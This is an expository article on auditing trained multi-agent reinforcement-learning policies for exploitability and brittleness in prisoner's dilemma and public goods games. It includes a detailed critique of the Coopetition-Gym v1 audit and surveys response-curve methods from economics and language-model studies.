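# Behavioural audits of trained multi-agent policies: testing responses to partners' cooperation levels and timed deviations

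## Learned policies, their partners, and why average score is not enough

A behavioural audit tests how a trained multi-agent policy, or decision rule, responds when its partners change their behaviour. The auditor turns off the policy's learning, pairs it with partners the auditor controls, and records the policy's actions and each agent's reward. The aim is to find policies that others can exploit, or that break down when a partner acts unusually, before anyone deploys them.

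Most of these audits concern mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that AI systems increasingly face such situations, as single models serving single users are replaced by many agents acting for different people. It lists exploitability ("How easy or hard is it for other agents to exploit this agent?") among the agent properties worth measuring.

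### Policies, training and freezing

A policy is a rule that uses what an agent has observed so far to pick an action or assign a probability to each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts out more or less random. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. An episode is one complete run, and its return, or score, is the sum of its rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same method where several agents share an environment and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

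A policy's training partners usually learn too. In self-play, a policy plays against copies of itself, and in co-training, several separate policies learn together. Both arrangements can expose a policy to only a narrow range of partner behaviour. If all the agents learn to cooperate early on, the audited policy hardly ever meets a defector after that, and further training has little effect on how it would treat one. A good score is evidence only about on-path behaviour, meaning behaviour in situations that arise when agents play as they were trained to. All other situations are off-path.

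Before testing, the auditor freezes the policy's parameters. Otherwise the test would train the policy, and later trials would measure a different rule from earlier ones. A frozen policy can still react to its partner. For example, "defect if the partner defected last round" is a fixed rule, but the actions it produces depend on the partner's. Many learned policies also carry a memory of the current episode, which keeps working after the freeze. The auditor clears it between episodes so that one trial does not affect the next.

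### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more in that round whatever the partner does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Studies of the repeated game usually add that steady cooperation must earn at least as much as taking turns at defecting. These payoffs meet both conditions because taking turns averages 2.5 a round for each player and cooperation earns 3.

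Repetition matters because a player can now reward or punish what the partner did earlier. The examples below use ten rounds.

The prisoner's dilemma allows only a yes or a no. A public goods game allows degrees of cooperation. Each of two players has 100 units and decides how many to contribute. A player keeps whatever it does not contribute, and receives 0.8 of every unit that either player puts in. If player i contributes cᵢ and its partner cⱼ, player i earns

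100 − cᵢ + 0.8(cᵢ + cⱼ) = 100 − 0.2cᵢ + 0.8cⱼ.

For each unit contributed, the giver loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. If both players contribute everything, each earns 160. If neither contributes, each earns 100. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor earns 80 and the other earns 180. The cooperation level is the contribution as a share of 100.

Games this small make the arithmetic easy to follow, but they are limited evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that toy experiments with current language models cannot reliably show how advanced agents will behave in real settings, partly because the models' behaviour depends on how a game is worded and their training data probably included the famous games.

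### Equal scores, different policies

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional cooperator cooperates every round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round one and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. When either policy plays itself or the other, both players cooperate for all ten rounds and earn 30 each, so the two policies are indistinguishable in records of these games, however many are collected.

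If the partner defects in every round, the unconditional cooperator earns 0 and its partner earns 50. The tit-for-tat player loses only the opening round and then defects too, so it finishes with 9 and its partner with 14. Defecting therefore gains the partner 20 against the unconditional cooperator but loses it 16 against tit-for-tat.

Game theorists have long known that different strategies can produce identical play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares unconditional defection with a strategy that defects unless the other player cooperated at, say, the fifteenth decision point. Against a player who always defects, the two strategies produce the same moves and payoffs, because the condition for cooperating is never met.

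Selection by score can even favour a policy that is easier to exploit. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* models a population in which successful strategies spread. Tit for tat can invade a population of constant defectors because they cannot exploit it. Once it has taken over, one mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players can start a long run of retaliation that lowers their scores. Unconditional cooperators do not retaliate, so they can easily replace tit for tat. Defectors then quickly undermine the cooperators. The model describes evolution, not a learning algorithm, but the same problem applies to trained policies, because the ability to retaliate may not raise a policy's score among cooperative partners and may lower it.

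Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, give the same reason for auditing behaviour: two algorithms with indistinguishable average returns may react very differently to exploitation or to a partner's failure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem in a purely cooperative game based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup for a shared reward. The study used small tests with an obvious right answer. Some put the agent in an unusual kitchen state, and others paired it with an unusual partner, such as one that stands still or moves at random. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65% on these tests. Training from a wider variety of starting states improved the test results but lowered the average reward, so a developer who compared only average rewards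 would have concluded that the change made the agents worse.

### Exploitability, worst-case loss and brittleness

A policy can do badly with a different partner in several ways. The auditor can distinguish these failures with three measures, each of which compares a test run with a baseline of undisturbed play.

Exploitability is how much a partner can gain by switching from baseline play to a best response, the strategy that earns the partner the most against the frozen policy. Worst-case loss is how much the audited policy can lose to the most harmful partner, whether or not that partner gains. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance after a small or ordinary change of partner.

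In the baseline, the partner plays tit-for-tat and each side earns 30 over ten rounds. The brittleness test adds one mistake by the partner, which defects in round two and then returns to tit-for-tat.

| Audited policy | Exploitability | Worst-case loss | Loss after one mistake by the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 20 | 30 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 21 | 7 |

A partner playing against tit for tat earns the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when tit for tat can no longer punish it. The partner then scores 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. The partner that does the most damage defects in every round, which reduces the tit-for-tat player's score from 30 to 9 but earns the partner only 14. An auditor who looked only for profitable attacks would miss this loss of 21 and report only a small weakness.

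The last column reverses the ranking. Tit for tat is hard to exploit, but by this test it is more brittle than unconditional cooperation. After the mistake, the two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until the game ends. In a hundred-round game, the audited policy would lose 52 points from the same mistake, while the unconditional cooperator would still lose 3.

Game theorists have already separated a deviator's gain from the harm to everyone else. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, calls an arrangement resilient if those who deviate from it do not gain, and immune if those who stick to it do not suffer. In his example, each member of a group at a bargaining table gets 2 if everyone stays. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain get 0. Leaving hurts the person who leaves, so the arrangement is perfectly resilient, but a single departure cuts everyone else's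 payoff from 2 to 0. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games (2013)* uses a graded version of immunity, in which players who do not deviate lose no more than some amount r. The smallest such r corresponds to the worst-case loss. In the bargaining example it is 2, while exploitability is zero.

Worst-case loss can also fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Knott and colleagues point out that in Overcooked, a partner could stand at the delivery point and guarantee that neither cook earns anything, so every policy has the same worst case. A developer learns more from tests with a partner that pauses for a while or insists on delivering the soup it is carrying.

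A policy can also be poor despite having low exploitability and low worst-case loss. A policy that always defects, with a copy of itself as its baseline partner, scores zero on both measures but earns 10 where two cooperators would earn 30. An auditor therefore has to report the baseline score alongside these measures.

Exploitability depends on both the rules of the game and the policy. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes a repeated game that continues after each round with probability δ, and so lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. With δ = 0.9 the average is again ten, but the players never know that a round is the last. A partner facing tit for tat now expects 30 from steady cooperation, about 26 from alternating defection with cooperation, and 14 from constant defection. The exploitability of tit for tat drops from 2 to zero.

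### Intervening on the partner

Writers on audits often call the partner's altered behaviour counterfactual. Here the word means that the auditor intervenes by setting the partner's action and then observes what follows. Inferring a pattern from past play is a different procedure, and it can mislead.

Suppose two policies play a ten-round game and each chooses when to defect by the round number alone. The partner has learned to defect from round nine, and the audited policy has learned to defect in round ten. In the logs, the audited policy defects one round after its partner, just as a tit-for-tat player would. If the auditor makes the partner defect in round three and the audited policy keeps cooperating, then its defection in round ten was a response to the round number rather than to its partner.

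Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, using two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. During ordinary runs, the floor type always matched the side of the reward. Both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left, so they looked equally competent. The researchers then moved the reward independently of the floor. One agent still went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there, but the other did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had learned to follow the floor.

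Another of their experiments is closer to an audit of partners. Two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same time. The leader chooses at random and the other tries to match it. Watching them gives no evidence about which is the leader, so the probability that it is blue stays at 0.5 however they move. The researchers got evidence only by controlling one agent's move. When they forced red to go left, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823 if blue went right and fell to 0.361 if blue went left.

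Déletang and colleagues reserve "counterfactual" for the narrower question of what would have happened in a particular episode if one thing had been different. An auditor with a simulator can answer this too, by restoring the same state and random seed, changing the partner's action, and running the episode forward again.

### The steps of an audit

The tests vary a good deal in detail, but the procedure has a common order.

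1. Freeze the policy. The auditor also decides whether the policy should draw its actions at random from its learned probabilities, as in training, or always take the most likely one.
2. Choose the partner's behaviour. The simplest choice is a scripted partner, which contributes a fixed amount or defects from a set round onwards. A learning algorithm can instead search for a best response.
3. Run the episodes, enough of them to average out chance, and record the audited policy's actions along with both players' payoffs.
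4. Compare the results with a baseline, ideally one that starts from the same states and uses the same random seeds.
5. Classify the outcome. If the partner gains and the audited policy loses, the partner has exploited it. If both lose, the partner has done harm without gain. If the audited policy loses little or nothing, it has withstood this particular test.

In the public goods game, if both players contribute 50 each round, each earns 130 a round, or 1,300 over ten rounds. Now suppose the auditor sets the partner's contribution to zero in all ten rounds. A policy that keeps contributing 50 finishes with 900 and its partner with 1,400, so the partner has exploited it. A policy that copies the partner's last contribution gives 50 in the first round and nothing afterwards. It finishes with 990 and its partner with 1,040, both below the 1,300 baseline.

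Whether an outcome counts as exploitation depends on the baseline as much as on the policy. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner that always defects against an audited tit-for-tat policy earns 14, while the policy earns 9. Compared with mutual cooperation, where each player earns 30, the partner has lost 16 by defecting. Compared with mutual defection, where each earns 10, the partner has gained 4 and the audited policy has lost 1, so the outcome counts as exploitation.

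## The Coopetition-Gym audit and what it measured

In May 2026, Pant and Yu published a behavioural audit as part of Coopetition-Gym v1, a collection of simulated mixed-motive games for training and comparing multi-agent learning algorithms. The audit's static part varies how much the agents contribute, and its temporal part makes one agent stop contributing at chosen moments. No trained policy chooses any of the actions in either part, so the audit tests the games and gives very little evidence about how a learned policy would treat a partner whose behaviour changed.

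### The games and the algorithms

"Coopetition" is a business term for firms cooperating and competing at the same time. Samsung and Sony, for example, made LCD panels together while selling rival televisions. Coopetition-Gym models such relationships in twenty environments, or games. In the study, the games had two to six agents, and episodes lasted 40 to 200 steps. At each step, every agent chooses a contribution between zero and its endowment, the amount it has available for that step.

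Pant and Yu divide the environments into four groups of five:

- Interdependence: the rules that turn contributions into payoffs stay the same throughout an episode.
- Trust: the environment keeps a trust score for each pair of agents, and low trust reduces later payoffs.
- Collective action: several agents share a team's output, and the environment adds a bonus for agents with a record of steady contribution.
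- Reciprocity: an agent's reward rises or falls according to whether its partners contribute more or less than their own recent average.

They fitted four of the environments to historical cases: the Samsung–Sony venture, the Renault–Nissan alliance, the Apache web server project and Apple's App Store.

The platform separates an agent's payoff, which the game produces, from the reward that the learning algorithm tries to increase. Under "private" reward the two are the same. Under "cooperative" reward every agent receives the average payoff. The standard setting is "integrated" reward, which adds the partners' payoffs to the agent's own:

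Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ

Here πᵢ is agent i's payoff, the sum runs over its partners, and Dᵢⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1. Some environments add terms for loyalty or reciprocity. Pant and Yu interpret D as how much one party depends on the other, not as goodwill. In the Samsung–Sony game, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's.

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on these games, producing 25,708 training runs. In seven of the algorithms, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, while the other nine use information from all the agents during training. The audit adds 1,116 runs, 1,056 static and 60 temporal. They list the static runs under 18 policies: the 16 learning algorithms, a rule that contributes at random, and tit-for-tat.

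### The static audit

The static audit repeats the same procedure for each combination of algorithm, environment and random seed.

1. All agents contribute the same share of their endowments. The audit tries 21 levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and records each agent's return.
2. At 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, one agent, labelled agent 0, halves its contribution while the others keep theirs unchanged.
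3. If agent 0 gains and the others lose, the audit classes the case as exploitative.

The two-player public goods game illustrates what the second step measures. Player i earns 100 − 0.2cᵢ + 0.8cⱼ, where cᵢ and cⱼ are the two players' contributions. If both contribute 60, each earns 136. If agent 0 drops to 30 and its partner stays at 60, agent 0 earns 142 and the partner earns 112. The case is exploitative because agent 0 gains 6 while its partner loses 24.

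The last two columns of the table show how agent 0's reward changes if it also counts the partner's payoff.

| Shared contribution | Each earns | Agent 0 after halving | Partner after halving | Change in agent 0's reward, D = 0.1 | Change in agent 0's reward, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112 | 114 | 104 | +1.2 | −2 |
| 40 | 124 | 128 | 108 | +2.4 | −4 |
| 60 | 136 | 142 | 112 | +3.6 | −6 |
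| 80 | 148 | 156 | 116 | +4.8 | −8 |

Under Pant and Yu's general condition, harming a partner is worthwhile for an agent when its own gain is greater than D times the partner's loss. At a contribution of 60, this means 6 > 24D, so halving is worthwhile only if D is below 0.25. The threshold is the same in every row because each unit withheld raises agent 0's payoff by 0.2 and lowers the partner's by 0.8. All four cases therefore count as exploitative with D at 0.2, and none do with D at 0.3.

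Many of the published weights are well above 0.25. Besides the Samsung–Sony figures, Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* lists 0.35 and 0.85 for a game between a strong buyer and a dependent supplier. If the public goods game used any of these weights, the static test would detect no exploitation, whatever policy the partner had learned.

The choice of agent 0 also matters when the weights are unequal. The Coopetition-Gym documentation gives the example of a startup that puts a weight of about 0.8 on a platform's payoff, while the platform puts about 0.01 on the startup's. In the public goods game, the platform would gain by halving its contribution, but the startup would not. An audit in which only agent 0 deviates tests only one side of such a relationship.

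This arithmetic does not involve a policy. The auditor sets the partner's contribution to 60 both before and after the deviation. A policy that always contributes 60 would therefore receive the same classification as one that cuts its contribution after the deviation, although the second would soon make the deviation unprofitable.

Pant and Yu report that in each environment, every algorithm received the same classifications. They attribute this to the audit's use of fixed actions instead of the trained policies' actions, and they call the incentive to exploit "a structural property of the environment".

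The number of runs therefore overstates how much the audit tested. Four deviations in each of 1,056 runs make 4,224 tests, but the algorithm's name has no effect on the outcome, so at most 240 of them differ (20 environments × 3 seeds × 4 contribution levels). The seed also has no effect in an environment with no randomness.

### The temporal audit

In the temporal audit, all agents contribute 50% of their endowments in the baseline. Agent 0 then follows one of five strategies.

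| Strategy | What agent 0 does |
|---|---|
| Full defection | Defects for the whole episode |
| Late defection | Cooperates, then defects from a switch point until the end; nine switch points between 50% and 99% of the episode |
| Early defection | Defects for the first 10% to 30% of the episode |
| Gradual ramp-down | Reduces its contribution in a straight line over the last 20% of the episode |
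| Final-step defection | Defects only in the last step |

As before, a strategy counts as exploitative if agent 0 gains and its partners lose. Pant and Yu found no exploitation in 504 late-defection tests. Gradual ramp-down was exploitative in 6 of the 20 environments, where it raised agent 0's return by between 0.004% and 0.41%. They give no separate figures for the other three strategies.

Pant and Yu index these runs by environment and seed, with no algorithm listed, so no trained policy could be responding to agent 0. The result must come from the environments, and the published formulas suggest several reasons for it.

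#### Payoffs within a single step

Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0* documents one of the two-agent environments in detail. Each agent has 100 units per step. If an agent contributes a and its partner contributes b, the agent's payoff before any adjustment for trust is

(100 − a) + 20 ln(1 + a) + 0.5 √(ab) (1 + 0.7m),

where m is the smaller of the two contributions as a share of 100. The first term is what the agent keeps. The second is a private return on its own contribution, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The third is its share of a joint product, which is zero if either agent contributes nothing.

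If both agents contribute 50, each earns about 162. If agent 0 contributes nothing while its partner stays at 50, agent 0 earns 100 and the partner about 129. Agent 0 loses about 62 in that same step, before trust can fall. If defection means contributing nothing, as "full defection" suggests, then defecting lowers the agent's payoff even in the last step, when no one can punish it afterwards.

If agent 0 makes only a small cut, from 50 to 40, its payoff rises by about 0.5 and its partner's falls by about 5. This meets the audit's definition of exploitation when D is below roughly 0.1, but none of the five strategies makes a small, steady cut. A ramp-down does pass through this range on its way to a low contribution. Pant and Yu attribute the ramp-down gains to a detection threshold: the environments' built-in sanctions miss small reductions from one step to the next. The shape of the payoffs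 could also explain the gains, but in this environment a ramp that ended at zero would lose far more in its last steps than it gained in its first.

These figures illustrate the formula and do not reproduce the audit's results. The same documentation page lists a utility of 85.1 for each agent when both contribute 50, but the formula does not produce that value.

A similar question arises in the collective-action environments. Pant and Yu's published formula for them sets the team's output at 25 × (total contribution)^0.7. Each agent receives an equal share of the output minus its own contribution. Suppose four agents can each contribute up to 50. If all contribute 25, each earns about 132 before any loyalty bonus. If one stops contributing, it earns about 128 and the others about 103, so stopping leaves it worse off.

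The result depends heavily on the constants, and the published values conflict. Pant and Yu state that self-interested agents would each contribute about 3.5 with these constants, but their payoff formula implies about 34. Coopetition-Gym lists 6.8 for the simplest team environment. If the code uses constants that match the lower figures, an agent could gain by stopping its contributions, and the loyalty bonus or the weight on partners' payoffs would have to remove that incentive.

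#### Built-in trust penalties

In the trust environments, a deviation also has later costs. *Trust Dynamics*, another part of the platform's documentation, sets out the rule. The environment compares a partner's contribution with an expected level and converts the difference into a signal s between −1 and 1. Trust, T, then changes as follows:

- after a positive signal, T rises by 0.10 × s × (Θ − T);
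- after a negative signal, T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5D).

Θ is a ceiling on trust, equal to 1 − R, where R is a record of past violations. A violation adds 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R) to R, and R decays by 3% at each step.

Suppose trust stands at 0.5 with no past violations, D is 0.8, and agent 0 defects at full strength, so that s = −1. Trust falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the ceiling drops from 1 to 0.4. If agent 0 returns to full cooperation in the next step, trust recovers by only about 0.01.

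The environment's code imposes this penalty whether or not the partner notices or responds to the defection. In the audit, the partner contributes 50% throughout. Defection can also end an episode early. Coopetition-Gym lists early-ending rules for nine of the twenty environments, most triggered by a collapse of trust or of the relationship. An agent that triggers one loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps.

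*Trust Dynamics* reports an earlier benchmark of the platform that indicates how strong these penalties can be. Agents that contributed at random averaged 47.7% cooperation, ended with trust of 7.1% and earned a mean return of 24,939. Agents that followed a constant rule averaged 55.0% cooperation, ended with trust of 98.7% and earned a mean return of 72,494. The environments favour steady contributions, and the temporal audit also uses a steady contribution as its baseline.

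In the reciprocity environments, Pant and Yu expect partners to enforce cooperation by contributing less after a defection. The partners' contributions never change in the audit, so they cannot enforce cooperation this way, and the audit does not test whether a trained policy can.

### Counts that do not match

Pant and Yu report 504 late-defection tests, but nine switch points, twenty environments and three seeds would make 540. The missing 36 could come from leaving out four of the 60 environment–seed pairs, or twelve tests for each seed, which might happen if two switch points fell on the same step in a short episode. Neither explanation has direct support. The platform's list of environments gives episode lengths and early-ending rules but does not connect them to the audit.

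Pant and Yu describe the ramp-down result in two ways. In the main text, they report exploitation in 6 of 20 environments. In an appendix, they give the figure as "6/20 environment-seed pairs", although the temporal audit has 60 such pairs. The exploitation rate is 30% if the six are environments and 10% if they are pairs.

The static total has a smaller discrepancy. Pant and Yu subtract 24 runs because one algorithm cannot run with only two agents. But elsewhere they count nine two-agent environments, which would make 27 runs with three seeds each.

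These differences do not affect the main result, because a missing group of late-defection tests would still not contain a trained policy. But they make it unclear which environments the figure of zero covers. Readers can check this in the audit records that Pant and Yu have released.

### What the results support

Pant and Yu make several claims that this design cannot support. They write that the audit records the policy, and that it distinguishes most sharply between algorithms in the trust environments. Both claims conflict with their finding that every algorithm received the same static classification. They later conclude that "trained policies do not exploit temporal switchpoints", but the switch-point tests included no trained policies.

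Pant and Yu also found that ISAC, an algorithm in which each agent learns independently, scored 0.62% to 1.29% higher than the best fixed contribution in the five collective-action environments. They cite the 504 tests to rule out the possibility that ISAC achieved this by timing its defections. The tests provide some indirect evidence, since abrupt late defection brought no gain against partners that contributed a steady 50%. But ISAC's agents played against other learning agents and settled on contributions of around 35% to 45%. They could also vary their contributions in ways that the five strategies do not include. To find out what ISAC was doing, the researchers would have to examine the actions its policies took.

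Finding zero exploitative cases also gives no information about worst-case loss. In the trust game above, a partner that keeps contributing 50 loses about 34 in a step when agent 0 stops contributing, but agent 0 loses more, so the audit does not count the case as exploitative.

Pant and Yu acknowledge some of these limits. They say the audit covers only fixed actions and fixed timing strategies, and does not directly test learned strategies such as deception that depends on what a partner has revealed. They describe the environments fitted to business cases as abstract models that do not authorise any real use.

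Even so, the Coopetition-Gym paper recommends the audit to people who deploy multi-agent systems, including in vehicle coordination, algorithmic trading and supply chains, as a way to check robustness to partner failure or manipulation. The version it reports cannot do this, because the results would be the same for any candidate policy.

They give better advice to developers who train policies under integrated reward for use in business, which is to check the resulting policies for the condition under which an agent gains by harming its partner. The check needs to use the partner's own payoff, since a real partner may not care what happens to the policy. In the public goods game with D at 0.5, halving a contribution of 60 lowers agent 0's reward by 6, so the test finds no exploitation. A partner whose reward put no weight on the other agent's payoff would gain 6 from the same move and reduce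 the audited policy's payoff by 24.

The audit is more useful to environment designers. It shows whether an agent gets a higher return by withholding contributions when its partners never react. If so, the environment can separate policies that resist exploitation from those that allow it. Otherwise, even an unconditional cooperator will pass, so passing is little evidence about the policy.

Pant and Yu's scripted deviations could be used in a real policy audit if a frozen trained policy chose the other agents' contributions at every step while agent 0 followed the same script. The auditor could then see whether the policy kept contributing or cut back when agent 0 deviated, and whether it returned to cooperation once agent 0 did.

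## Varying how much the partner cooperates

When a frozen policy chooses its own contributions, the same cut by a partner can raise the partner's earnings against one policy and lower them against another. In the public goods game, two players who each contribute 60 earn 136 a round. Suppose a scripted partner drops its contribution from 60 to 30 and keeps it there for 100 rounds. The fixed-action sweep in Coopetition-Gym would hold the other player at 60, but here the audited policy observes the drop and can respond from the second round.

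The table shows changes from the baseline of 136 a round.

| Audited policy's response | Partner, each round after the first | Audited policy, each round after the first | Partner, 100 rounds | Audited policy, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60 | +6 | −24 | +600 | −2,400 |
| Matches the partner's last contribution | −18 | −18 | −1,776 | −1,806 |
| Compensates by contributing 90 | +30 | −30 | +2,976 | −2,994 |

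In the first round every policy contributes 60, so the partner gains 6 and the policy loses 24. If the policy then matches the partner, both contribute 30 and earn 118 a round, which is 18 less than before the cut. The partner finishes 1,776 behind (6 − 99 × 18), so matching removes its incentive to cut, although the policy also loses 1,806. If the policy instead compensates by keeping the total at 120, the partner earns 166 a round and the policy 106. The partner then gains about five times as much as it would from a policy that ignored the drop.

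### Measuring a response curve

A response curve extends this test from one cut to the whole range of cooperation levels. It plots the audited policy's cooperation against its partner's.

1. Freeze the policy and choose the partner's levels, for example every ten percentage points from 0% to 100%.
2. Clear the policy's memory, start an episode, and hold the partner at one level whatever the policy does.
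3. Discard the opening rounds, when the policy has seen little of the partner, and average its contribution over the rest.
4. Record both players' payoffs, with the opening rounds included.
5. Repeat for the other levels, from several starting states, and for policies from several training seeds. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

The number of rounds to discard depends on the policy. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), the language model Llama 2 played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defected. The model took about five to ten rounds to settle into defection, so a ten-round test would have recorded mostly the transition. Payoff calculations should still include the early rounds, because a partner that leaves early may profit from them alone.

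The auditor should also plot a separate curve for each training seed. If half the seeds produce policies that match their partner's contribution and half produce policies that never contribute, the average curve rises by half a unit for each unit the partner contributes, even though none of the policies behaves that way.

### Slope, thresholds and direction

The slope determines whether cooperation pays for the partner. Suppose the audited policy settles on a contribution of a + bx when the partner contributes x. The partner then earns

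100 − 0.2x + 0.8(a + bx) = 100 + 0.8a + (0.8b − 0.2)x.

Contributing more raises the partner's payoff only if the slope b is above 0.25, which is the giver's cost per unit divided by the receiver's benefit. The matching policy has a slope of 1, the unresponsive one 0 and the compensating one −1. A policy with a slope of 0.1 rewards cooperation, but so weakly that the partner does best by contributing nothing.

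A threshold is a level at which the response changes sharply. For example, a policy might contribute 80 if its partner contributes at least 50, and nothing otherwise. If both contribute 80, each earns 148. If the partner cuts its contribution to 50, it earns 154 and the policy earns 124. If the partner cuts to 49, it earns only about 90. The partner therefore earns the most by contributing exactly 50. An auditor who tested only 0, 40 and 80 would find that the partner lost money by cutting from 80 to either lower level, and would miss that it could gain by cutting to 50.

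To test for asymmetry, the auditor lowers the partner's cooperation level step by step within one episode and then raises it again, without clearing the policy's memory. A policy that depends only on the partner's current level gives the same response curve in both directions. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects for good, stays at zero cooperation as the partner's level rises again. A gap between the two curves can also mean that the policy adjusts slowly, in which case the gap should shrink when the auditor holds each level for longer.

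### The strategy method

Economists measured response curves in people long before anyone audited learned policies. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used a variant of the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Subjects state in advance what they would do in each possible situation, so the experimenter sees their whole rule instead of one choice.

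Forty-four students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6. Each student first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table giving their contribution for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly selected member's contribution was set by their table, using the average of the other three's unconditional contributions, so any entry could affect a student's earnings.

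Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30%, 13 of the 44, were free riders who entered zero everywhere. Another 14% had hump-shaped curves: they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and gave less above that. The average curve rose despite the free riders. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications, totalling more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common type, and people who gave a fixed positive amount whatever others did were very rare. They also found that the studies had not always used the same criteria to sort people into types. Auditors who label curves will face the same problem.

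Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most deviations were downwards. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this bias, together with the free riders, explains why contributions usually decline when people play such games repeatedly. Contributions would also decline between two copies of a policy that gives 80% of what its partner gave last time. If both start at 60, they contribute 48 in the next round and only about 6 after ten such rounds.

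Fischbacher and colleagues had people play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a rising curve measured a willingness to reciprocate. Most audits use repeated games, where a policy may have learned to reciprocate only because doing so increases its own reward. An auditor cannot tell from the curve alone which explanation is right, but the partner's incentives in the tested game are the same either way.

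### Building partners for more complex games

In a public goods game, the auditor sets how much the partner cooperates by choosing a number. In a game played on a map, cooperating or defecting takes a long sequence of moves, so the auditor has to build partners that carry out those moves.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built the two extremes for a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board and earn 1 for every coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses 2. To get a cooperator, they trained agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. To get a defector, they trained agents to maximise their own. They then scored each audited policy in three ways:

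- *SelfMatch* is its reward when it plays a copy of itself.
- *Safety* is its reward against the defector, minus what a defector earns against another defector. A large negative number means that the defector does it a lot of harm.
- *IncentC* is what a partner earns by cooperating with the policy, minus what the partner earns by defecting. It is positive if cooperation pays for the partner.

| Audited policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
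|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

amTFT is a version of tit-for-tat for games like this one. It estimates how much the partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a limit, it defects long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. Paired with a copy of itself, amTFT scored almost as well as two pure cooperators did together, and it was the only one of the four policies that made cooperation worthwhile for a partner.

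In Coins, grim trigger behaved almost exactly like the defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich had it treat any move that differed from its own cooperative policy's choice as a defection, but there are many equally good ways to collect one's own coins. A policy that cooperates little with a cooperative partner may therefore be failing to recognise the partner's way of cooperating.

These tests give only the two ends of a response curve. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, filled in the middle by mixing a cooperative and a defecting policy:

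mixed policy = w × cooperative policy + (1 − w) × defecting policy.

The weight w ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One of the two games was Fruit Gathering, where players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. A defector fires often and a cooperator rarely. The aim was to build an agent that could estimate its partner's cooperativeness and reciprocate, but an auditor could use the same mixtures as partners with graded levels of cooperation.

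Wang and colleagues warn that the weights only rank partners. A partner with weight 0.6 is more cooperative than one with weight 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative. An auditor can still see whether the response rises with the weight, but the slope has no clear meaning. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) proposes a measure that could supply better units. It compares an agent's effect on the group with the effect a self-interested agent would have had in the same circumstances, given how the others behaved.

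### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Fontana and colleagues varied the partner's probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 for three language models that are now several generations old, with 100 games of 100 rounds at each level. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with partners at or below 0.4, and its cooperation rose most steeply between 0.6 and 0.7. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose less steeply. It cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with partners below 0.5, but did not cooperate fully even with a partner that always did. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time at every level below 1, and nearly 100% of the time at 1.

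Grim trigger produces a similar jump without a finely tuned response to the partner's average level of cooperation. A partner that cooperates with probability 0.9 first defects in round ten on average, so grim trigger cooperates in only about 10 of the 100 rounds, while tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 90. Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with standard strategies and found that grim trigger was the best match for Llama 3 at every level of partner cooperation.

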